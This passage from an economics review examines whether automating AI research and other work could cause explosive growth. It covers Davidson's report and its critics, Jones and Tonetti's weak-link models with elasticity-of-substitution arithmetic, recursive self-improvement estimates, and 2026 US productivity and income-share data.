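*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a network of research fields. Progress in one field can make research in others more productive, and higher output can pay for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. The paper tests this with a matrix showing how much 1% more of each input that can accumulate speeds up the accumulation of every other. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of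 all the feedback loops, is above 1. With one technology and one other input, this condition reduces to α + 1/(1 − φ) > 1.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Output in the model becomes infinite within six years. They assume this automation, so the six years are not a forecast from today. They find that the tasks people still have to do don't change the result if automation spreads fast enough.

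Ord doubts that the infinities in such models are as easy to reach as the equations imply. In the equations, each improvement contributes to the next immediately, but developers have to build a new AI system before it can help build its successor. If every round takes some minimum amount of time, capabilities can grow faster than exponentially but can't become infinite by a particular date. They could still become very large in six years, so his objection weakens the case for a singularity more than the case for very fast growth.

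*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automatable AI research from self-sustaining acceleration, which people often confuse. AI research is automatable when AI can match human researchers at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI progress would keep speeding up without additional human researchers or computing power from outside the feedback loop. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Even if he is right, acceleration might not be self-sustaining, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last.

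They estimate how strong the loop would have to be, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks. They assume that 1% more research effort yields 1% more software efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so one extra point must raise research effort by about 15% to lead to at least one more.

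To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is probably too high, but even a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is only 9% a point. The loop was therefore too weak, on average, to sustain itself over that period. However, they believe it is getting stronger, and the last few points could have had a much larger effect than the average.

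The loop could also strengthen for a while and then stall. Suppose training an AI system involves two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. AI may also improve faster at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, than at the broader work that makes up most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term. It could transform AI research and still have little effect on GDP.

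AI is already becoming more useful in AI research. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic compared the research decisions of Claude models with those of human researchers, in work cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Models released in 2025 did better than the people half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures measure work inside AI companies, not economic output, and they don't show that progress would keep speeding up if the supply of chips and researchers stopped growing.

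## Whether tasks that machines cannot do would hold growth down

Many economists doubt that machines will soon be able to do everything workers do. They think the tasks left to people could hold growth down for decades, even if AI became extremely good at everything else.

### The reviews of Davidson's report

The economist Benjamin Jones, who has written about AI and growth with Charles Jones, reviewed Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy. He thought 30% growth very unlikely, and objected to the argument that growth has risen tenfold before and could do so again. The size of the earlier rise depends on an ancient growth rate that nobody knows. Growth has risen tenfold if that rate was 0.3% a year and a hundredfold if it was 0.03%, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In his view, the record reliably shows only that growth rose by about three percentage points, which is no precedent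 for a rise of nearly 30.

Davidson accepted that the ratio is fragile and said he was now less inclined to rely on it. But he argued that an economist using the same reasoning in 1600, when growth had only ever risen by about 0.3 percentage points, would have ruled out the 3% growth that eventually came. He also suggested counting only growth rates that societies kept up for several doublings of output, which excludes arbitrarily low ones. These replies show that history doesn't rule out 30% growth, but they give little reason to expect it, and Davidson doesn't claim that they do.

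Benjamin Jones also pointed out that growth of 30% a year would multiply income about 700-fold in 25 years, whereas American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starving. Davidson answered that some people already consume $1 million worth of goods and services a year, against a world average of about $10,000, and that raising everyone to that level would take 18 years at 30% growth. Jones replied that poor countries stay poor largely because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no argument that AI would solve those problems. But he found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a century of it.

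His main objection was about bottlenecks. In 2018, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Progress like this made food cheap, and agriculture shrank from about half of GDP to a couple of per cent. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease: sectors that improve quickly become cheaper and take up a smaller share of spending, so overall growth increasingly depends on the sectors that improve slowly. The amount of computing a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year for decades, yet US productivity growth seems, if anything, to have slowed.

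Even when machines can do a task, they may not remove the bottleneck. A self-driving car replaces the driver, but more self-driving cars won't get anyone across town faster, and they may cause traffic jams. Faster travel requires a new invention. AI might help inventors come up with one, but they have to test their ideas, and if a test needs a bigger particle collider, someone has to build it first.

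Davidson replied that AI systems as capable as the best human experts could provide medical and legal advice, teaching and programming without new infrastructure. They could also coach plumbers and factory workers through their jobs. Once people had enough of these services, the AI systems could switch to researching something people still valued, such as much longer lives.

Jones expected doctors, lawyers and the owners of existing equipment to resist technologies that made their skills or assets worthless. Davidson agreed that this could cause long delays. But he thought that if even one region let AI automate its economy and grew explosively, other regions would either copy it or become a small part of the world economy.

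Another reviewer argued that output could grow much more slowly than productivity. If productivity rose by 30% a year, people might work 15 hours a week, retire at 35 or spend their money on handmade goods. Even if AI could replace people at every task, this reviewer put the chance of explosive growth at about 20% for productivity and almost zero for gross world product. Davidson replied that people could work less without reducing output if machines did the work. A third reviewer calculated that, at 30% growth, average income would reach $4 billion a year in about 46 years, and wondered what people would still want after that.

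Korinek notes in *Comments on GWP Growth* that GWP measures the goods people consume, plus investment in producing more of them. Most of the electricity and maintenance that AI systems use would count only as a cost of production. He imagines an island of people trading with an island of AI systems. The AI economy nearly doubles every year, but human GDP rises only modestly, because AI services are a small part of what people buy and the AI systems' demand for energy makes it more expensive. Korinek considers an outcome like this, where AI takes off but measured output does not, one of the central scenarios.

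### How one slow task limits output

The 2017 paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI. As Jones and Tonetti summarize it, growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research, but any tasks left unautomated might prevent this. Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold, and better engines could not have made up for that.

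The effect of a weak link depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays limited even if some tasks are done in unlimited amounts.

When σ is 0.5, the arithmetic is the same as for a job whose steps are done one after another. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, including two hours of software work. If the software work became instant, the job would take 98 hours, and a team could finish about 2% more jobs in the same time. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%.

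For other values, output rises by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of the economy in which productivity becomes infinite. To derive this, the model adds up one term for each task. At the start, each term equals the task's share of GDP, so the terms sum to 1. With σ below 1, a task's term shrinks as more of the task gets done, and at infinite productivity it disappears. The sum falls to 1 − s, and raising it to the power −σ/(1 − σ) gives the new level of output.

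Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to all the work that someone could do remotely on a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in this work would multiply output by 1.5^0.43, or about 1.19, an increase of just under 20%.

| Share of the economy with infinite productivity | Rise in output, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
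| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit, and when σ equals 1, a single infinitely productive task would make output infinite. The gain also becomes unlimited when s reaches 100%, because no weak links remain. The economy then consists of machines that make more and better machines, which is Davidson's case of full automation.

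The choice of σ explains a disagreement in the reviews. Benjamin Jones calculated that infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise income by 50%, which implies a σ of about 0.37. Davidson used a σ of two-thirds in the same calculation and got a fourfold increase.

Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on studies of how easily machines replace workers in the economy as a whole, which give estimates from about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as an upper bound because the studies also include the effect of tasks shifting from people to machines, which makes replacement look easier. They add that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. This decline is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't show how far below. If σ were 0.7, automating the same third of the economy would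 raise output to about 2.6 times its original level, compared with a 19% increase at 0.3.

The formula also assumes that everyone whose work AI takes over stops contributing, but many of them would move to the tasks that still needed people. If they all moved and did those tasks as well as the people already doing them, the 19% gain would become about 48%. Retrained accountants probably wouldn't be as good as existing electricians, so the true figure would be lower than 48%, but 19% is a cautious estimate even if σ is 0.3.

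### Jones and Tonetti's two simulations

The formula describes a single jump in productivity. To study growth over time, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. More automation leads to more ideas, which improve the machines and lead to more automation.

They based it on US data since 1950. They estimate that machines in the private economy improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks. If machines had been limited to the tasks they did in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023, however good the machines became at those tasks.

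Their first simulation continues this pattern. In the March 2026 draft, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. In May 2026, Charles Jones presented revised results, with slightly higher figures for the first simulation and growth reaching 13% by 2040 in the second.

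Even in the fast simulation, growth takes decades to explode, because output depends on the shrinking set of tasks that people still do. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, neither simulation ends in an explosion. Growth rises for a while and then falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the slow simulation, though, the next 75 years look the same as they would with full automation.

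The slow simulation supports sceptics of explosive growth less than its first decades suggest. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation by Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and eventually settles at n × Φ/(1 − Φ) if Φ is below 1, where n is population growth. In the slow simulation Φ is 0.95 and n is 1%, so growth would very gradually approach 19% a year. If Φ were 0.97, growth would approach 32%, which is above Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

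Φ depends heavily on how fast machines take over tasks, and Jones and Tonetti's measure of this is weak. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how much of each was automated in each decade. For the private economy, the answers imply that machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true figure is half that, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They report this sensitivity and call the measurement "heroic".

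### Why others expect faster growth

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post Bayesian Investor wrote after a talk by Charles Jones, accepts most of the model but rejects its pace of automation. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Once machines can do all the work that growth requires, the difficulty of replacing human tasks stops mattering, and the remaining limits would be things like energy.

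Jones and Tonetti's data for individual industries mostly end in 2017, so the data couldn't show a recent change in the pace of automation. But Bayesian Investor's main evidence is that AI can complete longer and longer tasks on a computer, and the author assumes that physical work will follow the same trend. The trend in computer tasks is weak evidence about Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades, which include calming a patient with dementia at night and rewiring an old building.

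Partial automation could also produce a short burst of explosive growth if it happened in less than ten years, according to *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's review of the arguments. Davidson's fourfold gain from automating half of all tasks would add less than 3% a year to growth if spread over 50 years, but about 15% over ten years and about 32% over five. Benjamin Jones's figure, a 50% gain, would add only about 8% a year over five years.

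Such a burst would need enough computer chips and robots to do the work. Epoch AI is very uncertain about how much computing power an AI would need to replace a worker, and how much the robots would cost. High demand could also raise the price of chips, although better technology would probably lower it again.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that weak links are the main reason the forecasts of economists and AI optimists differ so much. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts and found that they disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive, which supports the idea that forecasts differ more because of economics than technology.

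In Jones and Tonetti's model, the speed of automation makes the largest difference this century. Depending on that speed, growth is 2.5% in 2075 or income becomes infinite before 2060. The value of σ determines how much growth partial automation allows. Whether some tasks always need people determines the long-run outcome, but it may have little effect on growth for decades. Estimates for the near term vary less. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade, and a reply by Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7.

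### What the US economy shows so far

In his 2021 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that growth was about to take off. If machines were increasingly able to replace people, productivity should grow faster, and more of the economy's income should go to the owners of capital. He concluded that a take-off was not near.

It helps to look at both signs together. When σ is below 1, improving machines without giving them new tasks reduces capital's share of income, as happened with computers. A rising share therefore suggests that machines are taking over new tasks, but it can have other causes, such as higher profits in industries with little competition.

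US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November, which Axios reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That is close to the starting rate in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation. But output rose by only about 1.1% in those three months, and the annual rate assumes that this growth continues for a year. The government also revised its estimate upwards partly because of business investment in the AI build-out. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its AI systems make anyone more productive.

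Output per hour is a better test. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years.

The income figures look closer to meeting Nordhaus's second test. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. However, this share also falls when profits or rents rise for reasons unrelated to automation. The shift also began before recent AI could have had much effect. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of private business income rose from 33% in 2000 to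 42% in 2023.

Syverson (2026) considers AI too new, and the measurements too imprecise, to tell whether it has affected the economy as a whole. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* adds that earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data, because businesses first had to reorganize around them. Weak results in 2026 therefore don't rule out a later acceleration. The fast simulation is easier to check, because in it income per person grows by more than 6% a year by 2030. If productivity growth is still near 2% then, its timing will have been wrong, but the slow simulation could still end in either an explosion or stagnation.
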